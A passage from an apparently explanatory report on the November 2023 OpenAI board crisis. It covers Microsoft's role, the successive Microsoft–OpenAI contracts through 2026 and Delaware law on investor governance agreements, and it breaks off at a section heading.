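In a letter on Monday 20 November, staff threatened to move to the new Microsoft subsidiary if the board did not give way. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. They objected to the process as well as the result, writing that the way the board had acted had "jeopardized all of this work".

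Toner gives several reasons why so many people signed. Employees heard that the only alternatives were Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company, which she says was untrue. Some "were about to make a lot of money" from a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy employees' shares, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Others feared what Altman would do to them if he returned and they had not signed. She also accepts that many loved their colleagues and believed in the work. Toner was on the losing side, and nobody can tell how many of the 700 signers had each motive. The share sale does show that the staff, like Microsoft, had money at stake.

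Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because the employees now had somewhere to go together. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The directors wanted someone other than Altman to lead the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across most kinds of work. If he had taken the staff to Microsoft, the charity would have lost its laboratory, and he would have continued that work with much the same people, inside a company with no charitable mission and no board like OpenAI's.

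The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think those of November 2023 qualified. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had not wanted the company to fall apart. Her reported answer is defensible for a charity whose purpose is safe AI and not the survival of a business, but an investor with $13 billion in that business could hardly be expected to accept it.

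Others put legal pressure on the directors, though none of this reached a judge that week. Jones reported that investors were considering a lawsuit against them. Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*. Sutskever called his change of sides "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt to save the company.

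Nadella's aim is disputed. McCauley recalled from a discussion with him that he "wanted to restore things to as they had been", while Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. Both can be right, since Nadella also told the court that he had wanted to get OpenAI working again by helping Altman return, according to The American Bazaar. He had no need to demand Altman's return because the staff were already demanding it.

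### Bargaining over the new directors

By Tuesday 21 November the main question was who would sit on the board after the directors resigned. Altman was negotiating with the directors through Shear and D'Angelo, and he texted possible names to Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for their reactions. The court released the messages with the names blacked out, but a version introduced during Nadella's testimony in May 2026 showed most of the names, GeekWire reported.

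Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Scott was more emphatic: "Strong strong no." Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist whom Scott had suggested, because Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. His own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

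Altman eventually proposed three directors: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who would stay on from the old board. Smith thought Summers "too risky". He was worried for Altman rather than for Microsoft's products, because the new board would investigate the dismissal. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers' telephone number. OpenAI announced the agreement that night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on it.

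Musk's lawyers argue that these messages show Microsoft choosing the board of a charity. Nadella replied that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the directors could have ignored it, according to GeekWire. He said Microsoft could have done nothing if they had. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, none of whom was on the first new board. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors. Toner agreed that they technically had a say, but said that Microsoft's offer to the staff had given Altman much more leverage.

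The messages support a narrower conclusion than Musk's. Microsoft had no consent right, and Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection. But Altman did ask for Microsoft's approval, and neither candidate Nadella rejected became a director. The exchange largely met the Gunning criteria. Altman asked while the list was still open, supplied the names, and took account of the answers, although he allowed only hours for them. Microsoft therefore had far more influence over the new board than over the dismissal. It had that influence through Altman, who had no authority to appoint directors and a strong personal interest in who would judge him.

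The bargaining also affected the board's safety expertise. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who left. An investor is likely to want directors who will keep the business stable, and in this case nobody with comparable influence was asking for anything else.

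### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee WilmerHale's review of the dismissal. According to OpenAI, the firm concluded that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, "without advance notice to key stakeholders", and without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The finding about notice bears directly on Microsoft's complaint. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, as Fortune (2024) also reported. The committee endorsed Altman's return.

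WilmerHale criticized the directors for using a power they had without preparing for the result. It did not find that they should have sought anyone's agreement, and "advance notice" is a small requirement for a board.

People on both sides of the dismissal criticized how the board handled it. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Governance experts interviewed by Fortune (2023) during the crisis would not judge whether the directors were right about Altman, but several criticized a Friday afternoon video call held without the board's chair.

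Some witnesses at the 2026 trial said the board had followed bad legal advice. Experts consulted by Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The events support their view. A lawyer could confirm that four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, but the directors also needed to know whether their interim chief executive would defend the decision, what the staff would do, and how Microsoft would respond. Toner said Murati never understood that the decision's legitimacy depended on her support. Sutskever had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

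### The observer seat

Nadella asked for changes in OpenAI's governance during the dispute. He told Bloomberg on 20 November that "surprises are bad" and that it was "not good" for changes to happen without Microsoft "being in the loop". On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

Microsoft's observer seat would probably not have helped on 17 November, although it seemed to address the complaint directly. The four directors made their plans without the rest of the board, and even Brockman, the chair, knew nothing about them. A Microsoft observer would have known no more than he did. To be sure of a warning, Microsoft would have needed a written promise of notice before any change of chief executive.

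Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board on 9 July 2024, after little more than seven months. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reported that Microsoft's letter to OpenAI cited "significant progress" and confidence in the company's direction. Competition regulators may have mattered more. Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024) linked the decision to growing regulatory scrutiny and reported that Apple would not take a board role either. Meyer (2024) welcomed the outcome in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s board meetings*. A non-voting seat can still worry regulators if it lets a large company hear a competitor's plans.

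### The case for consulting Microsoft

Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, and many of its customers depended on them. Nadella said his priority on 17 November was continuity for those customers. A board that can disrupt services used by other companies has a practical reason to speak to the supplier of those services first, whatever its contracts require. That reason was weaker in this case because Microsoft had its own rights to the technology. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, "it all just doesn't disappear". Customers could have kept using the existing models, but they stood to lose the people who would build the next ones.

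A better argument is that the directors could have foreseen trouble, and Microsoft could have told them how bad it would be. Senior staff knew more than Nadella about how OpenAI's employees would feel, but only Microsoft could tell the directors whether it would hire those employees if they left. The directors decided without knowing this, and Toner says the answer changed their view of what was best for the mission.

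Part of the case against Altman was the directors' belief that he had misreported the decisions of the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft could also have helped to test this by checking what that committee had approved. Sutskever had relied on Murati's account of one such incident and had not spoken to the OpenAI lawyer whose opinion was in question. He later said second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

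However, the directors could have done most of that investigation without Microsoft, by interviewing the people named in the memo or hiring an outside firm, as their successors did. Microsoft was also an awkward source of evidence on safety, because its own Bing test in India was one of the incidents that had troubled the board.

### The case against

Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that OpenAI's board was "not a normal board" and existed to ensure that the public mission came ahead of "profits, investor interests, and other things". McCauley, another former director, had joined OpenAI believing it was "structured to resist pressure from investors". On this view, consulting Microsoft, the largest investor, about dismissing Altman would have invited the pressure that the structure was meant to keep out.

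This argument is a stronger reason not to obey Microsoft than not to consult it. Independent directors can listen to an interested party and discount what it says, and they would have had reason to discount much of what Microsoft said. In January 2023, Microsoft's president had told Microsoft's board that its investment in OpenAI might return $92 billion, and Nadella had encouraged Altman to start charging for ChatGPT soon. OpenAI's directors were weighing whether Altman could be trusted with a mission that might require the company to earn less. Nadella could have given them useful facts on that question, but his opinion would not have been disinterested.

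The directors feared that word would reach Altman. Toner said it was clear to all four of them that if he suspected anything he would "do everything in his power to undermine the board", so they told "essentially almost no one in advance" apart from their lawyers. Nadella worked closely with Altman and would have had good reason to ask him for his side of the story. By the morning after the removal, Nadella was texting Altman with an idea, which suggests that he sympathized with him. This does not prove that Nadella would have betrayed a confidence, and some of his anger came from being taken by surprise.

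Consulting Microsoft might have given it an effective veto, even if it had kept the plan confidential. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, so if Nadella had called the dismissal a serious mistake, the directors would have had to consider what he might do about it, even if he made no threat. Advance warning would also have given Microsoft more time to prepare its offer to the staff. But Microsoft needed only about a day to prepare the offer, which defeated the board, so secrecy gave the directors very little protection against it.

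The risk of a leak is the strongest of these objections, and it justifies keeping Nadella out of the deliberations in October and early November, but not ignoring Microsoft's likely response. Without speaking to anyone, the directors could have considered what a partner with $13 billion invested would do if the staff threatened to leave, and planned for it.

### Telling, consulting and asking permission

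Nadella complained that no board member had contacted him beforehand. Microsoft did receive notice before Altman did, but it came from Murati, who had not made the decision, and it gave no reasons and left no time to prepare. The table compares what the board could have done instead.

| | What it would have required | Would it have met Nadella's complaint? | Would the former directors have objected? |
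|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A director calls Nadella shortly before the announcement, gives reasons and answers questions | Mostly. He would have known whether fraud or a security failure was involved | Only a little. Altman would have had almost no time to organise |
| Consultation | The directors ask for his view before they vote and consider it | Yes | Yes. Word might have reached Altman, and Microsoft might have applied pressure |
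| Asking permission | The directors wait for Microsoft's approval | Yes, but he did not say he was entitled to this | Yes, entirely. An investor would have controlled the charity's choice of chief executive |

The board's and Microsoft's stated wishes were closer than the dispute suggests. If a director had given Nadella an hour's notice on the morning of 17 November and described two or three documented incidents, that would have addressed most of what he said about surprises in 2023 and explanations in 2026. It would also have carried much less risk of a leak than weeks of consultation. The decision might still have been reversed, because Nadella could have found the reasons inadequate and made the same offer to the staff.

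Advance notice alone would not have answered the other complaints. WilmerHale criticised the board for giving Altman no opportunity to address its concerns. Only consulting him would have met that criticism, and the directors regarded that as the most dangerous step. Employees demanded in an open letter that Altman return and the board resign. Notice would not have satisfied them, although a fuller explanation might have reduced the number who signed.

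## What Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI gave it, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI gave it a say over what happened to its money and to the technology it had paid for, but very little over who ran the company. As a result, Microsoft could not stop the board from dismissing the chief executive in November 2023, despite having committed $13 billion by then, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to reorganise itself two years later.

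Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and January 2023, and signed two main contracts each time. One made it an investor in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and set its share of the profits and its votes. The other, a joint development agreement, covered the supercomputers Microsoft would build and its licence to OpenAI's technology. Each new pair replaced the last, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. The two companies renegotiated in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

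The CMA blacked out many commercial terms before it published the decision. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave some of the missing figures in her January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. FindLaw reproduces the ruling as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The table draws on the decision, the ruling, trial testimony, press reports and the companies' own announcements.

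| | 2019 | 2021 | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1 billion invested; returns capped at $20 billion | $2 billion more; cap of $12 billion | $10 billion more; cap of $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | About 27% of the shares; no cap; OpenAI to buy $250 billion of cloud services | Microsoft stops sharing revenue on OpenAI products it resells; OpenAI's payments to Microsoft reportedly capped at $38 billion |
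| Licence | Exclusive right to sell one model for one year | Wider rights; OpenAI may also sell the technology | Exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology; OpenAI keeps the same rights | Exclusive until AGI; access to models until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Approval rights | Effective veto over "Major Decisions" | Effective veto continues | Vetoes, mostly typical investor protections | None announced | None announced |
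| Director of the charity | Right to appoint one, unused | Right to appoint one, unused | None | None | None |
| Staff inside OpenAI | Start date not reported | Start date not reported | By now, 20 people, later to be one for every ten OpenAI employees | No change announced | No change announced |
| Rights after AGI | None | None | None | Yes, until 2032; a panel must verify AGI | Yes, until 2032; no AGI clause |
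| Change of chief executive | Right to terminate reported but unconfirmed | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The three caps add up to $92 billion, the return that Microsoft's president described to its board in January 2023. OpenAI's charity was to receive any profit above the investors' caps. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining", according to GeekWire. The annual increase agreed in 2023 would have doubled the largest cap in about four years. Microsoft's return therefore depended on OpenAI's legal structure, and the 2019 deal let Microsoft block changes to that structure.

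### How the veto worked

An OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, describes the approval right. "Major Decisions" needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, the investors in the for-profit subsidiary. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each partner's vote counted in proportion to its contribution. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, so Microsoft alone could give or withhold that approval.

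Microsoft held this veto because it had contributed most of the money. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified at the 2026 trial that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in the for-profit company. He acknowledged that this gave it effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, GeekWire reported. Under the same contract, Microsoft would have lost the power to block a decision alone if other investors had together contributed more than it did.

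None of the examples in the memo involves choosing a chief executive. That choice was up to the charity's board, and Microsoft was not a member of the charity. The 2023 investment agreement left OpenAI's strategic direction, management and daily operation to a company that the charity wholly owned.

Nadella described a somewhat broader right in court. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said Microsoft could participate in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. On a generous reading, this might include the dismissal of a chief executive, since that can disrupt a company's commercial plans. But the memo's examples are all changes to the company's structure or finances, and a right to participate in those would not have helped Microsoft when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023.

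### The director Microsoft never appointed

Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, Microsoft could appoint a director to the charity's board, which would have brought it much closer to the decision to dismiss Altman. The CMA found that Microsoft never did so and that the January 2023 agreements, which came ten months before the dismissal, no longer included the right.

A Microsoft director would have had a vote and a legal right to inspect the company's records. The observer seat that Microsoft briefly held after Altman's dismissal came with neither. Even with a director on the board, Microsoft might not have been warned of the dismissal, because the four directors who voted for it hid their plans from two fellow directors, and four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven. But they would have been taking a greater risk, because they could not easily have argued that a Microsoft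 director had no right to know, and they would have had a majority of only one.

Microsoft also lost an informal link to OpenAI's board in March 2023. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left the board that month after more than three years as a director of both companies. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, mentions this overlap as one way a partner might have influence. Hoffman was not Microsoft's appointee and owed OpenAI a duty of confidentiality, so Microsoft could not have relied on him for notice.

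Microsoft had its own employees inside OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft had obtained the right to place 20 full-time staff there, and that it would later be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees. At OpenAI's size in November 2023, that would have been about 75 people. One company told the FTC that embedded employees were "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about technology. Microsoft's staff could tell it a great deal about how OpenAI built its models, but they had no reason to know what OpenAI's directors were discussing.

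### A right to leave

Some accounts of the litigation say Microsoft could terminate the 2019 deal if OpenAI replaced its chief executive, and they trace this to a court filing of January 2026. The claim is unconfirmed. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention such a right when she summarised the deal in her order that month, and it does not appear in GeekWire's account of more than 200 documents from the case. Even if the 2019 contract contained the clause, it would have mattered in November 2023 only if the companies had carried it over into the 2021 and 2023 contracts.

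If a contract gives the partner only a right to terminate, the board can dismiss the chief executive without warning and still comply with the contract. The partner learns of the decision afterwards and chooses whether to stay. If the contract also required consultation, the board would breach it by making that decision without asking the partner.

A right to terminate can still influence the decision, because a sensible board will want to know beforehand whether its partner would leave. The simplest way to find out is to ask, and a cautious board would also request a written promise that the partner would not use the right on this occasion. The partner could then refuse or demand something in return, which would turn its right to leave into something close to a veto. But this happens only if the directors think ahead and trust the partner to keep the plan secret.

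The pressure a right to leave creates depends on which side would lose more from a break. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, but a break would have hurt Microsoft too. Nadella testified that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core technical development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. The investment also diverted scarce computing power from Microsoft's own AI teams.

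Microsoft's licence made a break with OpenAI less risky for the company. Nadella made this point a few days after Altman's dismissal, when he said, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." The FTC quotes this remark in discussing what cloud companies gain from such partnerships. If Microsoft had ended the contract itself, its position would have depended heavily on whether it kept the licence.

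### Why the 2025 recapitalisation needed Microsoft's agreement

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The plan was a Major Decision because it was a change of structure. Wetter said in a deposition that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change. He also said that Microsoft had "Zero voting rights" and "We have no role, to be super clear."

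These answers are consistent only if Wetter meant that Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, because Microsoft did have votes as an investor. The CMA describes those votes as limited to matters that typically protect an investor's money, but a change to the company that owes the investor a return is such a matter.

OpenAI also had a deadline, because a group of investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank had made its financing conditional on the recapitalisation closing by the end of 2025. GeekWire explains that OpenAI could not complete the recapitalisation without Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft had an interest in OpenAI being well funded, but it could wait longer than OpenAI could.

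Microsoft and OpenAI signed a nonbinding outline on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to settle the final terms. They had to decide how large a stake in OpenAI Microsoft should receive in place of its capped share of the profits. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The lower valuation probably suited Microsoft, because a claim to a fixed sum converts into a larger stake when the company is worth less.

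The outline gave Microsoft a 32.5% stake, which new investment had diluted to about 27% by the time the deal closed on 28 October. At the deal's $500 billion valuation, the diluted stake was worth about $135 billion. Microsoft's returns were also no longer capped.

Microsoft also made concessions. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would no longer have a right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, which had let it supply new capacity before OpenAI turned to anyone else. OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which OpenAI's own statement confirmed.

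The recapitalisation also ended the arrangement that had given Microsoft its veto, in which investors voted according to the money they had contributed. The companies announced no replacement. With 27% of the ordinary shares, Microsoft could no longer block a decision simply because it was by far the largest investor. It had used its strongest consent right to obtain a larger and more conventional financial stake.

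### "Never rejected"

Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, and some of the evidence suggests that Microsoft was accommodating. The contracts made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to buy from anyone else. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had approved extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a venture with SoftBank and others that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in data centres.

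But the absence of refusals is weak evidence of how much influence the right gave Microsoft. The two companies were in constant contact, so Microsoft could object to a proposal before OpenAI formally requested approval, and OpenAI could then change or drop it without any refusal being recorded. The 2025 recapitalisation would count as an approval in Wetter's terms, although Microsoft agreed to it only after months of bargaining.

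The CMA saw internal documents showing that OpenAI approached Microsoft in early 2023 about a planned collaboration with another software company. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company seems to have built its own product on OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software can use its models. The CMA redacted much of its account of Microsoft's part in such cases, so it is unclear whether Microsoft effectively refused. Around the same time, Apple proposed building ChatGPT into its devices, and Microsoft eventually seemed content with that.

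In October 2024, OpenAI told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in the restructuring to gain influence over other matters. OpenAI had a motive for saying this, since it was seeking better terms from Microsoft, and earlier in the same investigation it had said that Microsoft could not materially influence it. The CMA replied that Microsoft's right in the restructuring was a kind of investor protection, but that the way Microsoft may have used it was "consistent with a high degree of influence".

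### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover. Losing that access could have harmed Microsoft more than any dismissal. The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a report by The Verge.

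This was a valuable safeguard for a charity that wanted to keep its most powerful technology out of an investor's hands. It also caused conflict, because the definition did not settle which work counted as economically valuable, or how to measure whether a system did it better than people. OpenAI alone would make those judgements, and it stood to gain from a declaration that freed it from its obligations to Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration based on a high-performing model.

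Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration before it took effect between the companies. Microsoft gained no vote on the question, but OpenAI's board lost the power to end part of the contract on its own authority. How well this protected either side would have depended on who chose the experts.

The companies also reduced how much depended on the panel's decision about whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reached AGI. The panel's decision would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's duty to share revenue with it. It could also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Lockwood points out in his notes on the deal that these methods did not include the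 models' architectures or weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Microsoft would therefore have kept access to the finished models and lost access only to the knowledge of how OpenAI had developed them. The programmer Simon Willison has collected the companies' successive statements on the AGI clause.

Microsoft became free to pursue AGI itself, alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power, but the companies set these well above what the leading models of the time had needed.

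On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, but two months later they removed the AGI clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported on 27 April that Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the models it resold. Microsoft's licence still ran until 2032, but OpenAI could now offer its products through any cloud company.

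The expert panel was in the contract for only six months. Since April 2026, Microsoft's access has run until a fixed date, and neither OpenAI's directors nor a panel can end it early by declaring that AGI has been achieved. This is more predictable for both companies, but the charity can no longer use the contract to withhold AGI from its largest investor before 2032.

### Influence or control

Nadella testified that the agreements gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Waters's *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (2026). Musk's lawyers argued that the approval rights amounted to control. The jury did not decide whether they did, because it found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*,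 2026).

The CMA had already examined much the same question for a different purpose. It opened its investigation three weeks after Altman's dismissal because Microsoft had seemed so important to his return. British merger law recognises several degrees of control. A company has material influence over another if it can affect the other's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals, and de facto control if it can determine that policy. The CMA could have reviewed the partnership as a merger only if Microsoft had moved from influence to control.

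In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft had accepted during the investigation that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. As evidence of influence, the CMA cited Microsoft's funding, its supply of computing power and its rights over OpenAI's technology. As evidence against control, it noted that OpenAI chose which models to build, had found other investors and computing suppliers, and had made deals that did not serve Microsoft's interests. OpenAI's board had also dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, and the CMA described Microsoft as influential in the events that followed but not the driver of them.

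Nadella was therefore right that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but its vetoes and its power over OpenAI's computing gave it much more than "rights to intellectual property". The CMA's conclusion also depended on timing, because the regulator gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's computers. The companies had announced the main change only six weeks earlier. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

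The FTC staff report, published two months before the CMA's decision, deals more directly with consultation. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff found that at least one of the three partnerships let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and that at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. They thought that such rights might let cloud companies influence developers, but that companies had used them to varying extents. The report does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

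To protect confidential information, the staff did not say which partnership included the right to advance notice. It could equally have belonged to Amazon or Google. If it was Microsoft's, and if "important decisions" included the choice of chief executive, OpenAI's board may have broken a contract on 17 November 2023. The CMA's account makes a breach less likely, since it describes Microsoft's formal governance rights as generally limited to typical investor protections. Nadella also based his complaint in court on Microsoft's position as the largest investor and a strategic partner, although citing a contractual right would have made it much stronger.

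## How far Delaware law lets a board promise an investor a say: the Moelis case and the 2024 amendment

If Microsoft had asked in early 2023 for a contractual say in who ran OpenAI, the board might not have had the legal power to agree. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law allows only the statute or a corporation's charter to limit the board's authority. A contract with an investor is neither, but companies had for years signed contracts giving investors this kind of say. A lawsuit involving the investment bank Moelis challenged the practice, and Delaware changed the statute in response in August 2024.

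### The founder's eighteen approvals

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company in 2007 and took it public in 2014. The day before the shares began trading, he and the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written approval before making 18 kinds of decision. These included borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, paying a dividend, merging with another company and changing the company's name. The board also needed his approval to appoint or remove any senior officer. Moelis was the chief executive, so the directors could not dismiss him without his consent.

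He could also name candidates for a majority of the board's seats, and the board had to recommend them to stockholders, whoever they were. He needed only a fairly small holding to keep these rights. By early 2024 he owned about 6.5% of the equity, but shares with extra votes gave him 40% of the vote. If his holding had fallen below the threshold, he would have lost most of the approval rights but kept a veto over any change of chief executive until he had sold about half of his remaining holding.

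A firefighters' pension fund from West Palm Beach, Florida, which owned some of the public shares, sued in March 2023. It asked the Court of Chancery to declare the agreement invalid on its face, so it had to show that the disputed terms could not operate lawfully in any circumstances.

### Why the Court of Chancery ruled against the agreement

The company replied that every contract limits a board's freedom. A business that promises to buy from one supplier cannot freely buy from another, and a lender may forbid dividends while its loan is outstanding. Nobody thinks such contracts unlawfully take power from the board, and the company argued that a court therefore has no principled way to strike down an agreement with a founder.

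In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) applied a two-step test in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. A court should first ask whether the contract is an ordinary commercial one or part of the company's internal governance. Laster treated the Moelis agreement as governance because it accompanied no loan, sale or supply of services, its only parties were the company, its founder and entities the founder controlled, and the board could never terminate it.

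The court then asks whether the contract removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgement, a test from the 1956 case *Abercrombie v. Davies*. Laster found that the 18 approval requirements together did so. The company objected that Moelis had only vetoes and could not order the board to do anything. Laster replied that a person who can block almost everything a board proposes has the power to decide. He did not rule on whether any one of the requirements was invalid by itself.

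A veto over the choice of chief executive might well have failed even without the other 17 vetoes. In *Schroeder v. Buhannic* (2018), the same court called appointing a chief executive a core function of the board. It said a stockholder agreement that gave stockholders this choice would be ineffective. The agreement in that case survived only because the court interpreted it as not giving them the choice.

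Moelis could have lawfully obtained most of what he wanted by putting it in the charter or by having the company issue him a single share with special rights. Laster accepted that some people might find the distinction between these methods and a contract bizarre. It matters in practice because a company that has issued stock generally needs a stockholder vote to amend its charter, while a board can sign a contract without one. It mattered less in this case because the prospectus had disclosed the agreement to everyone who bought shares in the offering.

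### An appeal decided on timing

On 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the fund had sued too late, almost nine years after Moelis and the company signed the agreement. The court applied laches, a doctrine that bars claims after unreasonable delay. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide whether the disputed terms were valid or what the 2024 amendment meant.

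Laches cannot bar a challenge to a contract that is void, meaning it never had legal effect. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the Moelis terms were at worst voidable, because the company could have put the same terms in its charter. A voidable promise is in effect until someone successfully challenges it. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that stockholders will find it harder in practice to bring such challenges.

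The Supreme Court therefore neither approved nor rejected the two-step test. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) wrote that it is hard to see how the older cases behind the test remain good law as written. Whether the test is valid now matters less for investors who hold stock, because the legislature changed the rule for them during the case. It still matters for a partner that holds no stock in the company making the promise, such as Microsoft, which held none in OpenAI's charity.

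### What section 122(18) allows

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18) to the state's corporation law, effective 1 August 2024. The section lets a corporation make governance contracts with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The corporation may promise not to take a specified action, or to get someone's approval before taking it. It may also promise that its board will act in a particular way. The section lists these promises only as examples, so it also covers promises of notice and consultation.

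The corporation must receive something in return, and the board sets the minimum. An investor's agreement to buy shares can be enough. The section also applies to contracts signed before August 2024, except where a lawsuit was already pending. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both stock corporations, so either could now give an investor a contractual veto over the choice of chief executive, unless its charter prevents this.

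The charter is the main limit. A promise is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter, or if the law would not allow the same promise in a charter. A developer whose charter lets a trust elect directors therefore cannot give that power to an investor by contract. A charter can also bar such contracts altogether.

The new section does not let an investor bind directors personally or penalise them for how they vote. If the board breaks the promise, the investor's claim is against the company. Section 141(a) and the older cases still apply to contracts that hand management to an officer or an outside manager.

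The amendment settles only whether the corporation has the power to make a promise, so directors' fiduciary duties still apply. Directors must decide whether making the promise serves the corporation, and a board that gave a favoured investor a veto for little in return could breach its duty of loyalty. According to the legislature's official commentary, the same duties apply when directors later decide whether to keep the promise. If keeping it would seriously harm the corporation, they may conclude that the company should break it and face the consequences. A court can also set a contract aside if the investor knowingly helped the directors breach their duties. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* notes that stockholders can still challenge what a board does under a valid agreement.

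### The dispute over the amendment

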